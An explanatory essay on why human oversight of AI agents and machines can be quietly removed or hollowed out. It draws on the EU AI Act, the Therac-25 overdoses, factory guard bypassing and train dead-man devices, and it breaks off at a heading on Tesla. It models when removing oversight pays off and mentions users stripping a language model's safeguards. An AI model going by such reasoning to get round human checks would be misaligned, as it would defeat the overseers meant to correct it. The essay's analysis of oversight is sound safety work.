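# Human oversight guaranteed by policy and human oversight required by design

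## What makes oversight removable or required

Human oversight of a machine means that people monitor what it does and can approve, stop or correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation gives someone the job, trains that person and provides the means to intervene. Some machines would run just as well, or better, without that person, while others would stop.

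Two companies might each pay their invoices using an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. At the first company, a setting makes the agent pause before every payment until a clerk clicks "approve". At the second, the agent prepares the payment, but the bank accepts it only with a digital signature, which takes a secret key that the clerk holds. The two arrangements look the same in everyday use, but they differ if a manager wants to remove the clerk from the process. The manager at the first company can change the setting, and payments go out faster. At the second, no money leaves the account without the clerk until the company renegotiates with the bank or gets the key and builds software to sign with it.

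The clerk behind the setting provides removable oversight because the system can work without it, so ending it takes only a decision or a changed setting. Oversight by the clerk with the key is required, since removing it would stop the system or force a rebuild. Quiet removal means ending oversight or reducing it to a formality without the people who rely on it finding out. For example, an auditor or insurer might go on believing for years that a clerk still checks every payment.

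Oversight guaranteed by policy and oversight required by design differ in degree. In most agents, the human's role is adjustable from the start. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models, calls the level of autonomy a "configurable parameter" that operators can set per task, per tool and per company policy. Changing a setting may require an administrator's password, a second manager's consent or a new software release, each of which makes removing the human a little harder. The safeguard provided by the bank key can also weaken. If the company copies the key to a server and lets a program sign, the bank still receives valid signatures, but the clerk is no longer involved.

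Oversight can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how its author's approval queue stopped enforcing the approval step when a required program file was missing. A gate that fails closed, meaning it stops the work when a check or a human input is missing, would have halted the agent.

### In the loop, on the loop

The usual terms for the human's position do not capture this difference. A person is "in the loop" when each action needs their approval, and "on the loop" when the system acts while they watch and can intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define these terms causally. A human in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without their contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, because the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override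 them. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine, while a short window for a veto is a switch.

By that definition both clerks are in the loop, since neither agent can pay without them. The definition describes the process as currently set up and does not specify who may change it. Baum and Laux themselves point out that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. If the boundary includes the manager with access to the settings, the approval click looks more optional than required.

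### Five questions for any system

Five questions help distinguish oversight guaranteed by policy from oversight required by design. They apply equally to a radiotherapy machine, a nuclear weapon, and an agent that pays invoices.

| Question | Approval is a setting | The bank requires the clerk's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the human? | Anyone with access to the settings | The bank, or whoever can take over the key |
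| What work does removal take? | A few minutes | A new agreement with the bank, or software that signs in the clerk's place |
| What function is lost? | None; payments speed up | All payments, until the new arrangement works |
| Who would notice? | Perhaps nobody outside the company | The bank, if signatures stop; perhaps nobody, if a program signs |
| Does the human exercise judgment, or is the human merely present? | Depends on whether the clerk reads the invoices | Depends on whether the clerk reads the invoices |

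The last row is the same for both, and it is a problem because a signature shows that someone used the key but not that anyone looked at the invoice. Baum and Laux hold that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer.

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that too many approval requests also lead people to approve mechanically.

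Human oversight is as ineffective when overseers lack authority as when they lack attention. As an example of symbolic oversight, EDPS cites England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The problem may be widespread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

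Oversight can be hollowed out, so that a person still gives approval but no longer really checks what they approve. This is a form of removal, and often the easiest, because nobody has to change the system. Even a design that cannot work without a clerk's key does little to prevent it.

### When removal pays

A simple inequality shows how the other answers fit together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an estimate from data. Removing the human pays when

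G > C + L + pS

Here G is the gain from removal over the period considered, C is the cost of re-engineering the system to run without the human, L is the value of any function still lost afterwards, p is the chance that someone notices, and S is the penalty if they do.

Suppose the clerk handles 200 approvals a day at one minute each, an hour of the clerk's time costs $60, and L and pS are zero for now. The approvals then cost $200 a day. If building around the bank's key costs $40,000, removal pays for itself in 200 days. If it costs $4,000, that falls to 20 days. If changing a setting is enough, C is close to zero and removal pays for itself on the first day.

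The need for a costly rebuild delays the removal of the human but doesn't prevent it for good, because the gain from removal (G) grows with every day of saved wages, while the cost of the rebuild (C) is paid once. Anything that makes software cheaper to write, including coding agents, shortens the delay.

With a 10 percent chance of discovery and a $100,000 penalty, the expected penalty, pS, is $10,000, or 50 days of savings. The expensive rebuild now takes 250 days to pay off and the cheap one 70. In the cheap case, most of the protection comes from the penalty rather than the engineering. A company confident that nobody will look can ignore the penalty, so it matters a great deal whether it can remove oversight unnoticed.

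Wages probably understate G. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that continuous review of an agent's individual actions defeats the autonomy for which people deploy agents in the first place. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each message, the time saved by delegating disappears. For such a system the gain from removal includes most of the reason for having it. (Their own answer is to move much of the oversight forward in time: the person sets rules and conditions for escalation before the agent acts, and inspects the results afterwards.)

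In the model, L includes the errors that the clerk used to catch only to the extent that the company itself pays for them. If a mistaken payment hurts a customer or a supplier, the loss enters the company's calculation only through S, and only if somebody finds out. The model also assumes that a person does this calculation, but nobody did when the missing file switched off the approval queue.

### Oversight and control

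In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) think that the phrase "human oversight" conflates two activities. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, through detection, repair and incentives. By these definitions, the clerk's approval and a spending limit in the agent's code are control, while a quarterly audit of the payments is oversight. The EU AI Act uses "human oversight" to cover approval, monitoring and intervention, and this wider sense is more common in law.

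The narrower terms still help show what a promise of oversight depends on. Manheim and Homewood observe that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs control. An alarm that flags an odd payment prevents nothing unless the person it alerts can block the payment. An audit is also almost inherently removable, because payments go through whether or not it happens. A control can be required for the system to run, but many are not. Manheim and Homewood's examples of controls include the instructions and training that keep a language model from producing unacceptable output. A user with direct access to the model may be able to replace the instructions or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which they class as circumventing a control rather than never having had one.

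The line between oversight guaranteed by policy and oversight required by design can depend on how the system is described. An inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as oversight of a separate machine or as the human part of one larger system, and management decides which. A more practical test is whether the products still ship if the inspector stays home.

Manheim and Homewood also propose a form on which developers would document each method of supervision. It has entries for the risks addressed, the human's involvement, the conditions under which the method works, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. It has no separate entry for who may switch the method off, which anyone worried about oversight being quietly removed would want.

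### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 14(3) then allows two kinds of measure, separately or together:

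- measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, "when technically feasible";
- measures that the provider identifies but leaves to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, interpreted the draft of this provision as sharing responsibility between the developer, who makes the system possible to oversee, and the user, who oversees it.

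Oversight can be removable even when the measures that support it are built into the system. Oversight that relies on a deployer's measures is generally removable too, since a staffing rule lasts only as long as the deployer keeps it. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, including staying aware of automation bias, overriding an output and halting the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The stop button is built in, but the system runs without anyone there to press it. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 demands on-the-loop oversight, in which the human is not a necessary link. They think it can protect people better than a human in the loop who only rubber-stamps outputs, provided that the overseer is prepared and able to act. With oversight of this kind, a system can meet every technical requirement of Article 14 without depending on its overseer. In terms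 of the inequality, the article mainly raises pS, the expected penalty, and does much less to raise C or L.

The Act's preamble comes closer to required oversight. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", but this wording does not address a deployer who removes the constraints because they are expensive.

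Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The software may not enforce this legal requirement, depending on how the provider and deployer implement it, because the match can appear on the screen before anyone has confirmed it. The requirement also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Lawmakers can therefore remove the second person in these areas, but they have to do so publicly.

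Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to either payment agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only where they assess creditworthiness. A manager who turned off the approval setting would still have other rules to consider.

Article 14 does not yet apply even to the systems it covers. An amending law dated 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' law firm summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in section 2. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the rules will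 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By that October, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, while the one on human oversight was still in development.

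## Safety interlocks on the Therac-25 and on factory machines

An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from operating unless a safety condition is met, such as a door being closed. Most interlocks check the state of the machine, not whether a person is watching it, so they are not a form of human oversight. But they can be left out or bypassed, as a clerk's approval of a payment can, and engineers have documented the consequences. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, left out interlocks that an older model had. Users of factory machines often bypass the interlocks.

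### What the designers left out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 produced X-rays by firing electrons at a target. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy, so X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, or beam-spreading magnets for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the wrong parts in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

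On the older Therac-20, independent electrical circuits monitored how the beam was spread, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. The computer only added convenience to a machine that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied largely on software to check that everything was in position. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or were trusting software more, but they do not establish AECL's motive.

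A manufacturer can probably drop a safeguard most cheaply when it designs a new model. The cost of re-engineering (C in the previous section's inequality) is then close to zero or even negative, because nobody has to dismantle anything and the new machine needs fewer parts. To customers, the lost function (L) also appeared to be zero. The Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

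### One overdose

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, an electron-beam dose of 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) to the upper back. The operator positioned him on the table, left the shielded room and sat at the control terminal.

The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready".

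Her correction had reached only part of the machine. When the cursor first arrived at the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. Because of a programming error, it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. The operator, who was experienced and quick, made her change and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were over. One routine therefore put the turntable in the position for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software apparently did not compare the two.

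The operator pressed "B" to turn on the beam. After a moment the machine shut down, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", the label for a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine listed the malfunction as a "dose input 2" error, but the hospital had no document that explained the phrase. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The display showed that 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered. Leveson and Turner explain that the concentrated beam had saturated the dose sensors, which caused the low reading. Operators could continue after a pause by pressing a single key, "P" for "proceed", and when she pressed it the machine fired again.

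The patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. He then pounded on the door. The operator had not seen or heard him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, over an area of about a centimetre. A physician suspected only an electric shock, and the hospital went on using the machine that day. The patient died of complications from the overdose five months later.

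The operator was in the loop, since the beam came on only when she pressed a key. But she could not tell from the screen that the patient was in danger, and the number it showed suggested the opposite. She also had good reason to treat the pause as routine. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that malfunction messages were common and that most were unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Pressing "P" had become a habit, like routinely approving software prompts.

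### The fault that the Therac-20 had hidden

Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to reproduce the malfunction. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. An AECL engineer who tried the procedure more slowly reported that he could not reproduce the malfunction.

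News of the fault reached Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago that trained students on a Therac-20. Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits triggered the same programming error and blew the fuses. AECL had borrowed software routines from the Therac-20 for the Therac-25.

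On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance because the independent circuits kept the beam off. Users had encountered the fault for years without knowing it was dangerous. The circuits had protected patients so well that nobody had a reason to look for the error in the software, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the two machines shared routines. When AECL designed the Therac-25 without those circuits, it could not have known everything they were preventing.

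The effect of removing a safeguard is hard to predict from its record, because a long period without accidents may mean that the safeguard is unnecessary or that it has been working. Investigating the blown fuses would have shown which was the case. Leveson and Turner recommend that designers record the reasons for their decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. This would help with safeguards whose purpose somebody once understood, but not with the programming error, which nobody had found.

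### Why hospitals could not see the difference

Eleven Therac-25s went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients, one of whom already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdoses. A fourth died of cancer.

| Accident | Outcome for the patient | AECL's early response |
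|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose | Suspected a faulty position switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Survived with scarring and minor disability | Replied that neither the machine nor an operator's error could be the cause |
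| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Died five months later | Suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist explained how |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Died in April 1987; already had terminal cancer | Found a different software fault after a week of checking hardware |

A machine with an interlock and a machine without one look the same until something goes wrong, and even then the Therac-25's display showed a low dose or none. Most of the other evidence about the machine's safety came from AECL. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently excluded software errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. The operator who testified about the malfunction messages had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that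 an overdose was virtually impossible.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the position switches and claimed that this had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000, although it had not been able to reproduce the suspected switch failure. A physicist in Yakima later wrote that, because AECL had installed additional safety devices, the staff there had not believed that an overdose had occurred. AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hospitals were unlikely to learn otherwise from the authorities, because US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such accidents.

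A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the position of the Therac-25's turntable. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to install one in November 1985, but AECL did not do so at the time. The bureau also wanted a dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, so that nobody could continue by pressing "P". AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three. The change would have made no difference in Tyler, where the operator pressed it once. Leveson and Turner also report that a clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

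### Putting the hardware back

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter instructing hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key for editing, remove its cap and fix the contacts open with electrical tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards, and that it implied the inconvenience to operators outweighed the need to disable the key. A hospital that did not know why the tape was there would have had little reason to leave it in place.

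The second Yakima accident involved a different programming error. Before each treatment, the software ran through a set-up routine hundreds of times, and each pass added one to a counter. Any value other than zero made the program check the turntable's position. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the software interlock would not stop the beam from coming on with the turntable in the wrong position.

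The FDA no longer accepted that it was enough for AECL to fix each error after somebody found it. One of the agency's directors wrote that it could not find every way the software might fail. The final plan, of July 1987, included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength, whatever the software did. It also added an independent sensor for the turntable and an interlock to keep the beam off when the turntable was out of position. Malfunctions in the dose-measuring system would end the treatment and require the operator to enter all the values again. The operator would also have to hold down a foot switch while parts of the machine moved, much like the pedals that check that a train driver is present.

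These changes made the software one safeguard among several. But thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A hardware interlock that depends on the same program as the machine may not provide an independent check.

### Why workers bypass guards

The usual interlock on a factory machine is a switch on a guard, such as a door or cover that separates people from moving parts. The machine runs only when the guard is closed and stops if someone opens it. AECL removed interlocks from the Therac-25 before its customers saw it, whereas a factory guard arrives with its interlock in place, and the people who bypass it are often the ones it protects.

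The best-known evidence comes from a German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), conducted for HVBG, the federation of the country's industrial accident insurers. The researchers collected 940 general questionnaires in 2004, about 65 percent from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other participants in training courses. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37 percent of protective devices were bypassed, permanently or some of the time.

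This figure is an average of opinions, though people often cite it as a measurement. Company safety specialists put the share at just under a third. They may know their own machines best, or they may prefer not to think badly of them. An English press statement on the website of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, reported the result as at least 37 percent of stationary industrial *machines*, which is a different quantity because one machine can have several protective devices.

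A newer survey also relied on expert opinion. The insurers' research institute questioned 840 safety specialists between late 2019 and summer 2022, according to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The institute concluded that workers or companies had tampered with more than a quarter of all machines, and it attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to the tampering. Both surveys suggest that bypassing is common, but they count different things, so they do not show whether it has become less so.

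The 2006 study's second questionnaire is more useful for understanding why people bypass safety devices. Inspectors filled it in at factories for 202 cases in which they found or heard about a bypassed device. Because every case involved a bypass, the sample can't be used to estimate how common bypassing is, and it probably overrepresents bypasses that are easy to see. But the inspectors could ask operators directly what they gained from bypassing the device.

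About a quarter of the operators gave faster work and higher output as a reason for the bypass. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing, clear faults more efficiently or set up the machine more quickly. In just over 9 percent of cases the bypass was necessary for the work. Apfeld and colleagues also found that 30 to 40 percent of the machines bypassed for automatic running or for set-up offered no safe way to do that job with the guard working. Of the machines, 58 percent dated from 1995 or later.

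Operators bypassed the guards mainly because the guards made it harder to do what their employers wanted, rather than out of carelessness. Employers tolerated the bypassing in almost 60 percent of the cases and expected it in about 14 percent. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device.

The study suggests that workers on machines with bypassed guards underestimate the danger, even though they risk their own hands and so have more reason to be cautious than a company whose errors harm its customers. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the hazard from the bypass at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the operators' lower ratings to experience, because people who work without the guard every day and usually come to no harm conclude that nothing will happen. The inspectors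 recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, although they could not attribute all of them to the bypass.

Guards can also stay bypassed without people noticing. Five percent of the operators did not know that somebody had bypassed the guard on the machine they were using. More than two-thirds of the bypasses made for a particular task stayed in place when the machine returned to automatic running. About 90 percent of the bypasses were quick to reverse, so an operator could restore the guard when an inspector arrived.

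### Reducing the motive

One response is to build guards that are harder to bypass. An older European standard, EN 1088, quoted by Apfeld and colleagues, required interlocks that people could not easily get around. Its successor, ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (current edition 2024), sets out how designers should choose and install interlocks. It defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Under this definition, designers cannot dismiss a bypass by an ordinary worker with ordinary tools as unforeseeable misuse.

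The standard's eighth clause, "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", begins with the design of the whole system and a procedure for designers to follow. It then covers "additional measures" that make defeat harder, such as a switch that responds only to a specially coded counterpart on the guard. The standard's highest level of coding has more than 1,000 variations. An annex deals with the motivation to defeat interlocks as part of risk assessment.

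The German findings support this order. If a guard blocks the operator's view, a window or a better position for the controls removes a reason to bypass it. If the machine can't be set up with the guard closed, the designer can provide a set-up mode with other protection, such as slow movement. This mode deliberately gives up some of the guard's protection, but full protection returns when the operator leaves it, whereas most of the bypasses in the study stayed in place. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, written with two German accident insurance bodies, Hofmann (2022) also attributes most tampering to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept.

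A simple calculation shows why the motive for bypassing a guard matters so much. In the German cases, bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average. If a guard slows a worker down by 10 minutes per shift (an invented figure), and we ignore the risk of injury or punishment, the worker recovers the time spent on the bypass during the second shift. The designer could make the bypass take ten times as long, or 120 minutes, or improve the guard so that it slows the worker down by only one minute per shift. Either change means that the worker needs 12 shifts to recover the time. But over 220 shifts, the worker would still save almost 35 hours by bypassing the guard that is harder to bypass, compared with about three and a half hours for the improved guard.

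Making a guard harder to defeat raises C, as defined earlier, while reducing the motive to defeat it lowers G. Reducing the motive is usually more valuable for a safeguard that has to last for years. It also still works when management tolerates tampering, because workers who gain nothing by defeating the guard don't need a rule to stop them.

Much of this is up to the manufacturer. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, writes that manufacturers must prevent incentives for tampering as well as tampering itself. But they may not know enough about the work to do this alone. In more than half of the German cases, the company had bought the machine without considering what its operators or maintenance staff wanted.

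Some safeguards can't be made convenient, because a check meant to make someone stop and think doesn't work without the delay. Designers can still eliminate unnecessary stops. If the Therac-25 had stopped for fewer trivial malfunctions, operators would have had more reason to take Malfunction 54 seriously.

### Parts that block and parts that do the work

The door of a front-loading washing machine has a switch that prevents the drum from turning while the door is open. The door also keeps the water in, so if someone defeats the switch and runs the machine with the door open, it will flood the floor. The machine needs the door to wash clothes, whereas the switch only stops it from running. Most factory guards are more like the switch, because a press can shape metal just as well without a guard.

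Only some of the parts on the Therac-25's turntable were needed for treatment. The target was necessary for making X-rays. If AECL had left it out, X-ray treatment would not have worked and the first hospital to test the machine would have complained. The position switches, and the interlocks that AECL did leave out, contributed nothing to the treatment, so hospitals could use the machine for years without noticing if they were absent.

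Dependence of this kind protects a part from permanent removal, but the part may still be out of place at times. The Therac-25 needed the right parts in the beam to treat a patient properly, but it could fire without them, and it did so during the overdoses. A machine with a necessary part may therefore still need an interlock to stop it when that part is missing or in the wrong position.

Designers can make a machine's operation depend on a person in a similar way. ISO 14119 covers trapped key systems, in which a key moves between locks on different parts of a machine. A worker who enters a dangerous area can take a personnel key along, and the machine cannot start until the key is back in its lock. Unlike an approval setting, this requires a physical object that the worker controls. As with the clerk's signing key, a copy works just as well as the original. The standard therefore has a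 separate provision on the reproduction of keys, and it includes uncontrolled spare and master keys among the readily available objects that people can use to defeat an interlock.

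## Driver alertness devices in trains and cars

Many trains stop if the driver lets go of the controls, and cars that can steer themselves usually warn a driver who seems to have stopped supervising. Such devices require a person to be present for the vehicle to operate. Requiring attention is harder, because sensors can measure only signs of it, such as a foot on a pedal, a hand on the steering wheel or eyes pointing at the road.

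### The dead-man's pedal

A dead-man's device requires the driver to continuously hold down a pedal or keep a handle in position. If the driver lets go, the power cuts out and the emergency brakes come on. The device is an interlock whose safety condition is the driver's presence. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), which covers its network in New South Wales, requires the device to fail closed, so a train can't travel faster than 10 km/h unless the device is working, and a fault at higher speeds must trigger the brakes.

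The standard makes an exception for "isolation", which means switching a safety system off under an authorised procedure so that a train with a faulty part can still move. Any other way of getting around the system is "circumvention", which designers have to prevent. Therefore only the railway, not the driver, can authorise running a train without the pedal.

### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003 a four-car train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. Less than 90 seconds later it entered a left-hand curve at about 117 km/h, overturned and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's report of the state's safety investigation, estimates that the train would have stayed upright below about 110 km/h.

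The investigators thought it highly probable that the driver became incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the train at full power. He had severely blocked arteries, and a separate Special Commission of Inquiry concluded that he had a cardiac arrest. The dead-man's device should have stopped the train.

On this model, the Tangara, a driver could either twist a handle or hold a pedal in its middle position. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal applied the brakes. But the investigators found that the resting legs of someone over 110 kg could hold the pedal in the middle, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. They tested this with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, in a simulator and then on a moving train. Measurements on six trains help explain the result. Setting the pedal took a deliberate press of 84 to 96 newtons, but the brakes then stayed off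 until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly half as much.

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The authority commissioned studies and risk assessments but did not fix the pedal. Its medical procedures for drivers were weaker because they were based on the false assumption that the device was infallible.

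Testing would not have revealed the weakness, because every test involved someone who was conscious. Drivers checked the device every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator light came on. The device passed a functional test even after the accident.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the handle of a signal flag between it and the desk, much as factory workers bypass machine guards. Investigators found matching wear marks in the rear cab of the wrecked train and in all 29 other cars they sampled, but no evidence that the driver of the wrecked train had used a flag. Drivers had complained of something like repetitive strain injury from the dead-man controls, which may partly explain why some of them wedged the pedal.

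The guard was supposed to be a second safeguard. He could have called the driver, rung a bell or applied the emergency brakes, but he realised the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. The NSW Ministry of Transport attributes this to several causes besides his own inaction. The authority had not taught guards to recognise a speeding train. At least 37 percent of trains had broken the speed limit on that stretch in January, so high speed there may have felt normal. He was probably very tired, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. His oversight was removable because the train ran equally well whether or not he was paying attention.

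The ministry recommended that the authority urgently correct the pedal, teach drivers and guards to work as a crew, and make sure nobody could use cab equipment to defeat a safety device. The Special Commission recommended at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacity on every train, according to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) by ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator. The commission also wanted automatic train protection, which slows a train that exceeds its permitted speed. This protects passengers without anyone having to check whether the driver is alert, but it is expensive to install. According to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020), the work was still unfinished 15 years after the commission's final report, and the forecast for equipping the Tangaras was September 2022.

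### Vigilance devices and reflexes

The weight of an incapacitated driver's legs could hold down the Waterfall pedal. A vigilance device tries to prevent this problem by requiring the driver to respond repeatedly, at intervals. Under the ARTC standard, on a freight train with a single driver, a light comes on after 40 seconds without a response, an alarm sounds after 50 and the emergency brakes come on after 60. Holding the button down does not count as a response. On task-linked versions, using the power control, brake or horn also resets the timer, so a busy driver sees fewer prompts.

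A study for the Special Commission concluded that the vigilance device on some of the state's intercity trains would have prevented the Waterfall accident. The ministry agreed that it could have, but warned against treating such devices as a complete substitute for a working pedal. A train at 117 km/h covers almost two kilometres in 60 seconds, about the distance from Waterfall station to the curve.

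The larger problem is that responding can become a reflex. In *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) studied the German Federal Railway's device, which drivers had to release briefly at least once every 35 seconds. In interviews, about 50 drivers described drowsiness as fairly common, and some told of drivers who had their eyes closed, or were snoring, but still worked the device a few times before the warning horn sounded. They said that using it became "second nature" after several months. Most drivers settled into a steady rhythm of releasing it every 10 to 20 seconds, well before any warning.

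Peter and colleagues put people in a dark, silent room with a pedal and recorded their brain waves. One recording showed long periods of very low alertness, down to light sleep, during which the person worked the pedal on time and received no warnings. The person released the pedal during short bursts of arousal and could then drift off again. The researchers suggest that trained people learn to rouse themselves just enough to operate the device. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had also found that drivers could operate the device correctly at low levels of alertness.

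These are sample recordings from a room designed to make people sleepy, so they do not show how often drivers doze on real trains. But in related experiments on monotonous roads at night, even untrained people operated a simulated version of the device satisfactorily while their driving got markedly worse. Although the device was good at detecting someone who could no longer move a foot, it was poor at detecting someone who had stopped watching the road. Its signals were loud and regular, whereas a test of attention uses faint signals at unpredictable times. Adding such a test to a cab might distract the driver.

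Cameras come closer to measuring attention because they track the eyes. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a fixed camera on nine locomotive drivers in a simulator, and eye-tracking glasses on five of them. Both systems showed promise, but neither was reliable enough to use. The camera lost sight of drivers when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they became tired, so the data were worst when drivers were tired and monitoring mattered most. The glasses lost track of one driver's pupils for five minutes.

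Drivers may also object to a camera for reasons other than accuracy. In 2016 a tram derailed in Croydon, south London, killing seven people. Its driver had probably lost awareness. Rail Engineer reported that the drivers' union called a strike when the operator tried to introduce a device that monitors alertness. Dunn and colleagues note that workers fear managers will use recordings to punish them.

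### Tesla's Autopilot

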